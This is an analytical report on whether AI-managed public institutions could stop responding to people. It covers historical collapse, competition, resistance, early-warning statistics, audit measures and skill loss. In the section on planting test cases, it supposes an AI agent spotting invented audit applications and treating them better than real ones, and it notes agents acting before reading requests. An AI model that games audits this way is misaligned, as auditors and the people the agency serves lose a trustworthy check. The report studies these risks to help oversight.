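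The method calculates a state's risk of ending at each age. If 200 states reach age 100 and 20 of them end within the next ten years, the risk at that age is 10% per decade. Scheffer and colleagues found that this risk rose steeply for about the first 200 years and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, and few people live past 100. Because the risk for states stopped rising, a few lasted far longer than 200 years, although Chinese dynasties seem to have had a limit of around 300.

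The rise in risk suggests that states lost resilience as they aged. Tim Kohler, who co-wrote the study, thinks that droughts and other disasters were often just triggers, and that a society's internal condition determined whether it survived them. The proposed causes of lost resilience include environmental damage, inequality, institutions that extract wealth from the population, and growing complexity, as in Tainter's theory. The study does not establish which of these mattered.

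The levelling off is poor evidence that an old state has become safe. If some states are much sturdier than others from the beginning, the fragile ones end first, and the states that reach 200 years are mostly sturdy. The average risk could then stop rising even if every surviving state were still getting weaker with age.

Economist Robin Hanson's essay *Will World Government Rot?* cites one study that found that a company's risk of disappearing does not depend on its age, and another that found that older companies grow more slowly. If both are right, a company can lose much of its ability to adapt without becoming more likely to disappear. At a constant risk of 5% a year, for example, a start-up and a sluggish 80-year-old firm can both expect to last another 20 years. Slow growth is only a rough sign of poor adaptation, since an old company may already have reached everyone who wants its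 product. Still, survival despite poor adaptation is close to what this report asks about, although these companies were run by people.

AI-managed institutions might also age in the way Hanson says large software does. As programmers add features, the software's parts come to depend on one another in haphazard ways, so each further change gets more expensive and people make fewer of them. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but the owners of large systems almost always replace them in the end. AI that writes code well could make both reorganising and replacing much cheaper, but somebody would still have to decide to do it. A bank's managers can scrap its old payment system because they do not rely on it to know how the bank is doing. If AI ran the whole bank, its shareholders or a regulator would probably have to make that decision.

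None of these findings measures responsiveness directly. The premodern states also depended on farmers and soldiers. If AI removed that dependence, the risk for an old and neglectful state might be more like the flat risk that Hanson reports for companies.

### What competition rewards

Competition between states has sometimes punished those that neglect their people, but it doesn't always. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, attributes the success of the modern territorial state to advantages such as standard weights and measures, a better-organised economy and a greater capacity to wage war. A state could have these advantages whether it treated its people well or badly.

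MacInnes and co-authors, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued in 2024 that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. Under such pressure, they wrote, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A technology that seems beneficial can therefore make people worse off if it gives an advantage to states that treat them unequally.

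Suppose two rival states each have 100 units to spend. While people do the work, a state that spends 30 on schools and clinics raises its income to 150 the next year and soon outspends a rival that put everything into weapons. If AI does the work, the same 30 units add nothing to income. The state that spends nothing on schools and clinics can then put 100 into machines and weapons against the other's 70, and the other has to cut its clinics or risk defeat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that governments will face this pressure. With no authority above them, states put their own strength first, and the ability to automate labour could become the source of economic competitiveness.

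The argument is weaker for states that are secure or very rich, because they can spend money on people without falling behind. It also assumes that neglecting people is efficient. If Farrell and colleagues are right, rulers who do not know what their people think will make serious mistakes, and a rival that listens to its own people could benefit from those mistakes.

Less competition would not necessarily help, though. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reports a computer simulation of Old World farming societies in which internal crises ended about 30% of states and rivals annexed the rest. Its very largest empires had few neighbours strong enough to invade them, and all fell to internal crises. Hanson worries that a world government would also lack outside rivals and would find it easier to suppress dissent and entrench itself. A state that used AI to dominate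 its neighbours would likewise face only internal threats, and AI would have weakened several of those.

### Would people let it happen?

A sociological objection to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that people rarely lose so much influence without resisting. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such accounts for including feedback that makes the process worse but none that slows it down. In these accounts, society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas past technological upheavals led to organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

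Jedlička imagines a similar conflict over AI, between companies and workers whose income depends on it and people who have lost jobs or control over their lives. Countries would also diverge, because the European Union, the United States and China regulate AI differently. Resistance might begin long before AI could do most work. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations of powerful AI provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. People who expect AI to disempower them could therefore act early enough to prevent it.

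Some people are already resisting AI. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and union campaigns against replacement by AI. Surveys up to 2026 show that the public is conflicted about what AI will do to jobs and how far to trust it. That fits a forecast of conflict better than one of passive acceptance. But Jedlička acknowledges that the protests are not large enough to halt the spread of AI, and governments such as the UAE's have kept expanding their plans. The events of 2026 therefore support the claim that people will object, but they are little evidence of whether objecting will work.

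The best reply to Jedlička is that resistance may work only while employers and governments still need people. In the most successful action so far, American screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023, with AI among their main concerns, and won limits on how studios could use it. The studios still needed people to write scripts. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolution. Jedlička reads this as a failure to take conflict seriously, but it could equally be a forecast of who would win.

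The historical examples are also less encouraging than they first appear. Parliament made breaking machines punishable by death in 1812, the army suppressed the Luddites, and the looms stayed in use. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. Societies have usually corrected themselves, but those that didn't are less likely to have survived for us to study, and Jedlička warns against relying on the same luck with AI.

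Gradual change may also give people fewer occasions to resist. The Luddites could see the loom that threatened them. In the southern care agency, 19 people don't get a visit one year and another 19 the next, and no single day is worse than the one before. Under Kuran's theory, their silence may not mean consent, and Jedlička thinks the process could continue for a long time before unrest erupted without warning. Whether the unrest changed anything would depend on what people could still withhold. Screenwriters could stop a studio's production, but people waiting for a care visit have nothing comparable to withhold.

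## Early warning signs

If neglect can continue for years without a crisis, people who want to prevent it need a way to detect it early. Scientists who study lakes, the climate and ancient societies have identified statistical signs that a system may be close to an abrupt change. These signs can help show whether an institution is losing its stability, but they are much less useful for showing whether it still responds to people.

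### How critical slowing down works

Many systems recover more slowly from small shocks before an abrupt change, a pattern called critical slowing down. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. If the bowl becomes shallower, the ball returns more slowly, and a gentler push can send it over the rim. Someone who could not see the bowl could tell it was getting shallower by timing the ball's return.

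The backlog of a passport office can behave in the same way. Let x(t) be the number of cases by which the backlog exceeds its usual level in week t. A simple model is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise, where a = e^(−r)

The noise stands for each week's new disturbances, such as staff illness or a rush of applications, and r is the recovery rate. Suppose a computer failure adds 100 cases to the backlog:

| Recovery rate r | a | Extra cases left after 1 week | Extra cases left after 4 weeks | Variance of the backlog, compared with the noise |
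|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 61 | 14 | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 90 | 67 | 5.5 times |

The last column follows from the formula. Variance is the average squared distance from the usual level. Each week the backlog keeps a² of its old variance V and gains the variance of the noise, s². In the long run the variance stops changing, so V = a²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1 − a²). Variance is higher in the slow office because old disturbances are still there when new ones arrive.

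An analyst who has only the weekly figures can therefore look for two signs. Each figure becomes more like the previous week's, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation, and the figures swing more widely.

Researchers can estimate the recovery rate from either sign, but agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than some assume. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2026) showed in *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* that the estimates are mathematically linked whatever process produced the data, and that in a complete record their agreement depends mostly on the first data point. Missing values weaken the agreement, and outliers can make a system look more resilient than it is. Government statistics often have both problems, for instance when a computer failure stops an office from counting its cases one week and staff enter two weeks'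 cases the next.

### Eight centuries of tree-cutting

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues looked for these signs among early farmers in what is now the southwestern United States in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021). Archaeologists can tell from the rings in a beam what year the tree was felled. The researchers counted the trees felled each year between about AD 500 and 1300 to get a yearly record of building activity. Building slumped five times, and most of the slumps came with changes in where people lived, how they built and what pottery they made.

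Scheffer and colleagues removed the long-term trend from the record before each slump and measured autocorrelation in a moving window, usually 60 years long. Autocorrelation and variance both rose before all but one of the transformations. To test whether this could be luck, the researchers generated 1,000 randomised versions of each series. Such a set of rises in autocorrelation would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000 (P = 0.0038). Drought alone did not explain the transformations, because other years of poor maize harvests had passed without one.

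The exception was the most dramatic change, when the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region in the late 1200s. The signs before it were erratic. This may be because the record for that period is short, but Scheffer and colleagues think a harsh climate and outside pressure were more to blame than growing fragility within the society.

The researchers also considered whether autocorrelation rose because people increasingly did what they had done the year before, whatever the conditions. This explanation bears directly on unresponsive institutions, but they found little evidence for it. Building activity became more variable, which growing unresponsiveness probably would not have caused. In most periods, tree-cutting also followed the conditions for growing maize more closely over time, although only one of these correlations was statistically significant.

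The tree-cutting record alone could not show whether a society was recovering slowly or ignoring its circumstances, because both can produce figures that resemble the previous year's. To tell them apart, Scheffer and colleagues needed a separate record of the conditions people might have been responding to.

Their study also looked only at periods that ended in a transformation. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that had changed abruptly by chance and found that selecting such systems for study raises the rate of false positives. A fairer test would include societies that did not transform.

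*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two regions of the American Southwest. Perhaps 20,000 people left the core of the Mesa Verde region by the end of the thirteenth century, after a period of violence. In the Zuni region people stayed, but within one generation they moved from scattered houses into planned towns of up to 1,500 rooms, with no direct evidence of violence beforehand. Settlement sizes became more varied before both changes. The size of public buildings, which the researchers used as a measure of religious and political institutions, became more varied only in Mesa Verde. They conclude that Zuni's institutions probably managed the change. A rise in variance may therefore precede a successful reform as well as a disaster.

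*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), a study of students practising mathematics, makes the same point about individuals. A student's performance may become less stable before the student gives up or has a breakthrough. In the study, about 78% of the students who showed early signals later had a major change in their grades, but the signals do not indicate whether grades will rise or fall.

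### False alarms and misses

In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) found no critical slowing down before major stock market crashes in three American and two European markets. Prices did become more variable beforehand, but of the 16 strong rises in variability in 115 years of the Dow Jones index, seven were false alarms. The researchers suggest that the shocks grew larger while the markets' ability to recover stayed about the same. An institution could fail in the same way, since a large enough shock can break one that recovers quickly from small shocks.

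The signs have done little better in lakes, on which much of the original theory was based. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested them on long records of plankton from nine lakes and found that most of the signs did no better than chance. One version of a machine learning model recognised 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but it also raised false alarms in 80% of the series in which no such transition was coming.

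Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues reported a similar result for honeybees in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (November 2026). They used temperature records from ten hives, five of which had a parasite infestation and eventually collapsed. They scored each warning sign by how often it would rank a hive that collapsed as more at risk than a healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In the daily data, autocorrelation scored 0.48 and variance 0.32. A falling average temperature, which requires no theory of tipping points, scored 0.57 in the daily data and 0.66 in more detailed data. Ten hives are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that measuring a system's condition directly may work better than looking for patterns in its fluctuations.

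Proverbio and colleagues also simulated colonies that were approaching collapse. Warning signs appeared, but they became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of frequent measurements. In that time, a public agency that publishes quarterly figures would have about 17 data points. An AI-managed agency could record its backlog every minute, which would help, but its developers might update the software every few months. Each update could change the pattern of fluctuations for reasons unrelated to stability.

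The absence of warning signs does not prove that an institution is safe. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show that in a complex system the signs can stay hidden until very close to the tipping point if researchers measure the wrong variable. For example, a ministry might monitor its backlog and miss a loss of public trust. The signs can also appear when no tipping point is near. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signs but never have a critical transition.

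### Why an unresponsive institution may give no signal

Even a perfect version of this method would detect only a loss of stability. The southern care agency provides 101 visits when people need 120, and it recovers from a computer failure in about a month, a recovery rate of roughly 0.1 a day. If it installed AI agents that cleared disruptions faster, the rate might rise to 0.5 a day. With the same disturbances as before, the autocorrelation of its daily figures would fall from 0.90 to 0.61 and their variance by about 70%. An analyst looking for critical slowing down would correctly report that the agency was becoming more resilient, even though the same 19 people would still go without care.

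The signs would be more useful where neglect eventually threatened the institution. Scheffer and colleagues illustrate their theory with a model in which people judge how serious society's problems are but also copy one another's attitudes. As the problems get worse, the average attitude at first hardly moves, then fluctuates more, and finally flips. This resembles the town in Timur Kuran's theory, where everyone suddenly joins a protest. But Kuran's townspeople hide what they think, so a survey might miss the fluctuations. And if AI allowed a government to ignore or prevent the protest, there might be no tipping point to detect.

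A fall in the response coefficient would be a better warning. The coefficient compares changes in what an institution does with changes in what people need or want, so measuring it requires information about both the institution and the people.

### The public as a thermostat

Political scientists have estimated something close to the response coefficient for decades. Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka compare the public to a thermostat and policymakers to the heating. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, write the model as

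R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they get, and R is how much more they want. If spending rises to meet demand, R should fall, just as a thermostat stops calling for heat once the room is warm. Researchers then test whether governments spend more after R has risen.

Suppose that people want as many visits as they need from the two imaginary care agencies. After the first year's rise of 20 visits, the northern agency's response leaves R at 4 and the southern agency's leaves it at 19. After five such years, R is 20 in the north and 95 in the south. The warning sign is a call for more visits that keeps growing, whatever the government announces.

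Real surveys are less exact, because few people could say how many visits their region should provide. The General Social Survey in the United States asked 31 times between 1973 and 2019 whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on things such as health and education. Researchers subtract the percentage who answer "too much" from the percentage who answer "too little" to get R. They cannot observe P*, so they use substitutes such as unemployment or consumer confidence. These substitutes let them estimate whether spending follows opinion, but not how close it comes to the amount people want.

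Van Hauwaert and colleagues found that opinions on education, the environment, health and welfare tend to move together. They attribute this partly to shared changes in how much spending people want, and partly to people's reactions to total social spending and to the president's party. If people judge spending in such broad terms, a national survey could easily miss an agency that had stopped responding to the public while the rest of the government still did.

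Governments also need to be able to find out what people want. *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States* (2013) reports that state spending on education and welfare followed opinion in the state only where the legislature was highly professional. Legislators elsewhere responded to the national mood. AI could help a small legislature, for instance by summarising what its own voters say about schools.

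One weakness of the thermostat is that R falls when people expect less as well as when they get more, and this would matter more with persuasive AI. A government could lower R by convincing old people that home care was a luxury, without providing any more of it. Surveys of need are a partial safeguard, because it would be harder to convince people that they can wash or dress themselves when they can't. The Health Survey for England, for example, asks older people which daily tasks they need help with and whether they get that help.

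### Whose wishes count?

The thermostatic model usually treats the public as a whole. In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to separate the influence of different groups. According to The Journalist's Resource, they compared what the government did on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002 with the positions of voters and interest groups. They concluded that rich Americans and business groups had substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens had little or none.

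"Independent" influence is the influence that remains after the analysis has accounted for what the other groups wanted. Wlezien points out in *On Policy Responsiveness* that majorities of rich and middle-income Americans agreed on more than 90% of the 1,779 issues. On average, the two groups' support for a policy differed by less than 6 percentage points. When two groups nearly always want the same thing, it is hard to tell which one the government is following.

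Wlezien therefore looks at the remaining issues, using his analysis with J. Alexander Branham and Soroka. When the rich and the middle disagreed, the rich got their way about 53% of the time. The gap was wider for changes to existing policy. The government adopted 36% of the changes that only the rich supported and 26% of those that only the middle supported. It adopted 19% of the changes that the poor wanted and both other groups opposed. Wlezien does not find this wholly reassuring, because if the middle decided policy, the rich would never win such a disagreement.

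These criticisms weaken the claim that ordinary Americans had no influence, but don't settle how much they had. Middle-income people may have got much of what they wanted because richer people happened to want it too. That overlap might no longer protect either group if governments handed work to AI, because an AI-managed institution could pursue a target that neither group cared about, such as closing cases quickly.

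Neither body of research can yet show whether AI has changed anything. Gilens and Page's data end in 2002, and the spending series that Van Hauwaert and colleagues used ends in 2019. Repeating both studies with recent data would be worthwhile, but a trend would take years to appear.

### Warning signs in a single agency

Complaints and appeals provide quicker evidence about an individual agency. One useful measure is the time from the first complaint about a fault to a change in the rule that caused it. This took about five years in the Robodebt and Dutch benefits cases, and less than two in Michigan. If the time increased, auditors would know that feedback was being delayed, but not at which stage.

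An agency could make its average correction time look shorter by starting the count late, for example by treating hundreds of similar objections as isolated cases until one reached court. It could also end the count early by making a trivial change to the rule. Even if nobody cheats, the average can mislead because it leaves out uncorrected faults. An agency that corrects nine small faults in a month each and ignores a serious one for ten years still has an average of one month. Auditors should therefore also publish the age of every known uncorrected fault. Many agencies report how fast they answer complaints, but no public data series for 2025 or 2026 appears to show how fast they change the rules that led to those complaints.

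A high share of successful appeals suggests that an agency keeps making avoidable mistakes. Britain's Ministry of Justice publishes such figures every quarter. In 2025, tribunals ruled for the claimant in well over half of the appeals they heard about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit.

A falling share is harder to interpret. Suppose 100 people appeal, and 60 of them would win. If the agency gives in to 50 of those 60 before their hearings, the tribunal hears 50 cases and the agency loses only 10. The share it loses has dropped from 60% to 20%, though it made just as many mistakes. Australia's welfare department did something similar when it recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt within days of her lawsuit. An agency can also discourage people from appealing. Since 2013, most British benefit claimants have had to ask the British benefits department to reconsider its decision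 before they can appeal, and appeals fell steeply after this change. Some of the fall may reflect errors the department corrected, but some people probably gave up.

Counting successful appeals also doesn't help detect a bad rule that judges accept. The Dutch Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing recovery of childcare benefits until 2019, so parents kept losing their appeals. A low success rate would have looked like proof that the tax office was treating them properly.

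Auditors could check for an accountability sink by measuring what share of complaints reaches someone who can change a rule. In a sink, that share would be close to zero, even if the agency replied politely to complaints. In an AI-managed agency, an AI agent with the authority to change rules could fill that role. The agency's logs could record what the agent had read before it made a decision, which auditors can't fully know about a human official.

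This measure is easy to fake, because receiving a complaint is different from considering it. An agency could forward a month's 10,000 complaints to its director, who would need more than 800 hours to spend five minutes on each. AI agents can have the same problem. In the study by Paliskara and colleagues, some agents placed orders before reading the requests they had received. A stricter measure would count only complaints that led to a recorded decision, with reasons, to keep or change the rule.

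No public figures of this kind appear to exist for 2025 or 2026. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman publishes similar yearly data on the complaints it upheld and the service improvements it recommended, but it usually sees only complaints that councils have failed to settle.

### Planting test cases

Measures based on complaints miss people who never complain. Auditors could avoid this problem by testing the agency with invented cases. They might submit 100 pairs of applications for home care that are identical except that one applicant in each pair can no longer wash or dress alone. If the agency offers that applicant more help in 80 of the pairs one year and in 40 the next, it has become half as responsive to this need.

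The response coefficient is undefined in years when need does not change. With this method, auditors create the change themselves, so they can test the agency at any time. Nothing else differs between the two applications, so a budget increase or a coincidence cannot explain the result.

But the test can only find problems that its invented people would run into. An auditor who completed the southern agency's form perfectly would get a visit and conclude that the agency was working properly. To find the fault, the auditor would have to imitate someone who leaves half the form blank, or who phones because the form makes no sense. Planted cases also would not show whether an agency would expand its service if thousands more people came to need care, because they test how it applies its rules to individuals.

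The obvious way to game the test is to recognise it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced the pollution during them. An AI agent might notice that an applicant had no past records, or that many applications used the same phrases. It could then treat the invented applicants better than the real ones, even without being instructed to, particularly if its training had rewarded it for passing tests. Auditors would need to use realistic records and unpredictable timing, and to keep their methods secret from the agency and its AI supplier.

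Governments already use planted cases, but often to catch help going to people who aren't entitled to it. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office tested the federal health insurance marketplace with fictitious applicants and found that it approved most of them. Auditors could use the same technique to find out whether people fail to get help they are entitled to, by planting cases with genuine-looking needs.

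### Measuring how far AI has taken over

Kulveit and colleagues propose a wider set of measures for whole societies. In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. In culture, they would measure how much popular content people still create and how common close relationships with AI have become. In politics, they would track the complexity of laws, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, and how effectively democratic procedures still influence outcomes. They would also watch for influence passing from one area to another, for instance through AI involvement in lobbying.

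Most of these figures would measure how much people's involvement had shrunk, which is a reason to expect institutions to become less responsive but not evidence that they have. The measure of how well democratic procedures work is closest to the response coefficient, but it is also the hardest to define. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for judging whether a social system serves people. They list as an open research question how AI that helps people differs from AI that displaces their influence.

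Many of the measures would be easy to game. A company could have a manager sign each of its AI's decisions, then report that people made them all. A legislature could shorten its laws by leaving the details to software. Content creators could put their names on AI-written work. The measures of spending would be harder to fake if banks had to label payments started by an AI system, but companies might then route those payments through a person.

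Some of the data needed to detect early warning signs exist. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published labour's share of output throughout 2025 and 2026, and the federal government updated its inventory of AI uses in April 2026. However, the inventory counts each system once, whether it drafts one memo a week or handles a million claims. There is no official figure for AI's share of GDP, and none appears to exist for the share of company decisions that AI makes.

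Researchers have also begun to study individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in people's real conversations with AI models. It cautions that deferring to an AI is not necessarily a problem, and suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win work because they are efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, counting the people still employed would not reveal the change.

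Another possible sign is the loss of an institution's own abilities. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses a model in which institutional capacity erodes by 8% a year. At that rate, half would be gone in a little over eight years. The figure is an assumption based on research into outsourcing and unused skills, not a measurement of AI-managed institutions. An agency could check for this loss by having staff decide a sample of cases without AI each year and comparing the results. Auditors would have to choose the participants, because the agency could otherwise keep a few experts just to pass the test.

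*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may cede authority before anyone detects the small losses of control that lead up to it. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and suggests that long-running studies might then detect it in time. Auditors can check a single public agency without waiting for that definition, by sending in test applicants and tracking whether complaints change its rules. An agency where AI made 95% of the decisions but test applicants got the right help would be responding better to people's needs than one where officials signed every letter but no complaint had changed a rule in years.

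## Could responsiveness be restored?

An agency where no complaint had changed a rule in years could be repaired only if people noticed the failure, someone still had the legal power to act, someone could do the work without the system, and those who benefited from the system couldn't block the change. All four conditions eventually held for Australia's Robodebt scheme. Welfare recipients could see that their debts were wrong, the Federal Court could rule against the government, staff could still calculate a debt from payslips, and the ministers who wanted the savings could delay the correction but not prevent it.

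To restore responsiveness, people would have to notice the failure, have the legal power to correct it, be able to do the work themselves, and be willing to go back. AI management could remove each of these conditions. People may not notice a failure if a fluent AI agent gives every refused applicant a plausible reason. Legal power can disappear when a legislature abolishes the office that supervised the old staff, or when an agency signs a contract under which only the supplier may change the software. Agencies lose the ability to do the work when staff retire and nobody replaces them. And each year of savings gives the treasury and the supplier more to lose from going back.

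The ability to notice failures is probably the easiest to restore, since auditors can send in a few hundred test applications. A parliament can return a legal power with a single act, but skills take years to rebuild. The ability to overrule people who benefit from the failures is the hardest to restore, because people who can block a change can also keep auditors out, vote down the act and refuse to pay for training. Few groups in a working democracy have that much power, though, so lost skills may be the more common obstacle.

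### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the study, in which Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, all performed without AI. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

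*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several weaknesses that critics have found in the study. The patients in the two periods differed, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way.

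A larger trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's before and after rates differed significantly. But AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

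Experiments on simpler tasks more often find that people do worse once AI is taken away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems, let some of them use an AI assistant, and took it away for the last three problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of those three, against 74% for the others. The researchers might have kept more weak participants in the AI group, so they repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Because participants chose how to use the AI, the difference might have had another cause. The sessions lasted only about a quarter of an hour, too short to show a lasting loss.

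*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews other mixed results. Software developers who learned a new programming library with AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for those who learned without it. But customer-support agents who had worked with AI kept some of their productivity gains when the system went down. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes that the effect depends on whether AI replaces a person's thinking or supports it.

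An office can lose skills even if none of its staff do, because experienced people leave. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that this can happen without anyone intending it. For example, an economist who can forecast distant risks will leave an office that keeps interrupting that work with urgent requests. The medical studies can't detect this loss because they followed doctors who stayed in their jobs.

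### Public bodies that could not leave

The British Post Office has been trying since 2012 to replace Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu runs for its branches. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and prosecutors, chiefly the Post Office itself, wrongly prosecuted more than 900 of the people who ran the branches (BBC, *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*). The problem is widely known, hardly anybody defends the system, and the Post Office has the legal power to change supplier, but it has no other way to run the branches.

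The Post Office has tried several ways to replace Fujitsu's Horizon system. It abandoned a move to Amazon and paid Fujitsu more than £95 million to extend Horizon for two more years, according to the BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon*. It then planned to build its own system by March 2024 for £200 million. Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation* reported that the estimate rose to as much as £2 billion and the Post Office dropped the plan. The delays in replacing Horizon became clear in October 2023. By then, according to an official notice on Find a Tender, no other supplier could have taken over before the contract ended in March 2025.

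The latest extension runs until March 2027 and costs £41 million before tax, the Post Office confirmed in response to a freedom of information request. About £3 million of the contract change is for parts nearing the end of their service life, according to a later notice on Find a Tender. Asian Trader puts the Post Office's spending on Fujitsu contracts since 1999 at £2.5 billion, including more than £600 million on extensions since the search for a new supplier began. The Post Office has since hired the consulting firm Accenture to take over running Horizon. In June 2026, for the third time, the Post Office delayed signing the contract for a replacement (Computer Weekly, *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*, 2026).

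American agencies have similar trouble. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) named the ten old federal computer systems that most needed replacing or updating. By February 2025 agencies had finished three, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). The 11 systems on GAO's new list are between 23 and 60 years old, and fewer and fewer people know the programming languages used in the Treasury's two. The Department of Veterans Affairs has abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records since 2001 and is on its fourth. A federal fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 modernisation projects by June 2025. Eleven of them had saved $13.5 million between them, though GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) forecasts much larger savings later.

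GAO chose these cases because they are some of the worst, and none of the systems is an AI agent. AI may make such moves easier, because it can read old code and write new code cheaply. An agency that had let its staff go could also hand the work to another company's AI without rehiring anyone. But it would still need people who could tell whether the new system worked. The Post Office's difficulties also suggest that writing the software is only part of the work, because staff in thousands of branches have to switch to the new system while customers are waiting.

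### Why restoring the old conditions may not be enough

Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. As a result, conditions that would have prevented a change may not be enough to reverse it.

Suppose an office has 100 skilled caseworkers, and a tenth of them leave every year. The office pays for ten training places a year. Twenty caseworkers must always be free for emergencies, and every two of the others can train one recruit a year. Ten caseworkers leave each year and ten recruits replace them, so the number stays at 100.

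Then the office gives the routine cases to AI and stops training. If it changes its mind after ten years and pays for the ten places again, this is what happens:

| Training resumes after | Caseworkers left | Recruits they can train in the next year | Caseworkers who leave in that year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 35 | 7.5 | 3.5 | The number recovers, passing 90 after nearly 20 years |
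| 14 years | 23 | 1.5 | 2.3 | The number keeps falling |

The budget that used to keep the office at 100 caseworkers will bring it back to that number only if more than 25 remain. With fewer, the office has to do something extra, such as bringing ten retired caseworkers back to teach. Nothing dramatic happens in the year the number falls below 25, and the AI may be working perfectly well.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) derives a similar result for people's ability to adapt. If heavy AI use pushes that ability below a threshold, returning to the original level of use doesn't restore it, and recovery requires direct investment in skills or other temporary help. Law may behave the same way. In the model in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), two jurisdictions with identical markets and cases can settle permanently on different limits to the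 penalties courts will enforce, only because they started with different limits. Both results are mathematical, and nobody has measured where such a threshold lies in a real office.

### What past restorations cost

Mancur Olson thought that defeat in the Second World War had freed West Germany and Japan from the interest groups that slow down stable societies. Hitler had abolished independent trade unions in 1933, Japan's wartime governments had suppressed theirs, and the Allied occupiers then broke up cartels and the large Japanese holding companies. Both economies grew very fast in the following decades, though probably in part because they were rebuilding. Both countries also became more responsive to their citizens because the occupiers insisted on democracy. Japanese women voted in a general election for the first time in April 1946. But the war had killed more than 50 million people,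 and Olson did not recommend it as a remedy. The effect would also wear off as new groups formed.

The Byzantine Empire simplified itself after losing its richest provinces. Arab armies took Syria, Palestine and Egypt between 634 and 642, and the government could no longer pay its soldiers as before. It came to support many of them with land, though historians disagree about when this began and how deliberate it was. Cities shrank and coins became scarce, but the empire lasted another eight centuries. Joseph Tainter thinks soldiers who farmed their own land defended it better.

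The emperor Justinian had managed a gentler reform a century earlier. He came to the throne in 527, and by the end of 533 his lawyers had condensed nearly 2,000 books of legal writing into one work, the *Digest*. By his own count, they cut three million lines to 150,000. *Will World Government Rot?* compares this to the way programmers reorganise old software so that they can change it again. No disaster forced Justinian to act. He had nearly absolute power, so the lawyers who profited from the old confusion could not stop him. But simpler law is not always more responsive. The *Digest* was in Latin, although most of his subjects spoke Greek.

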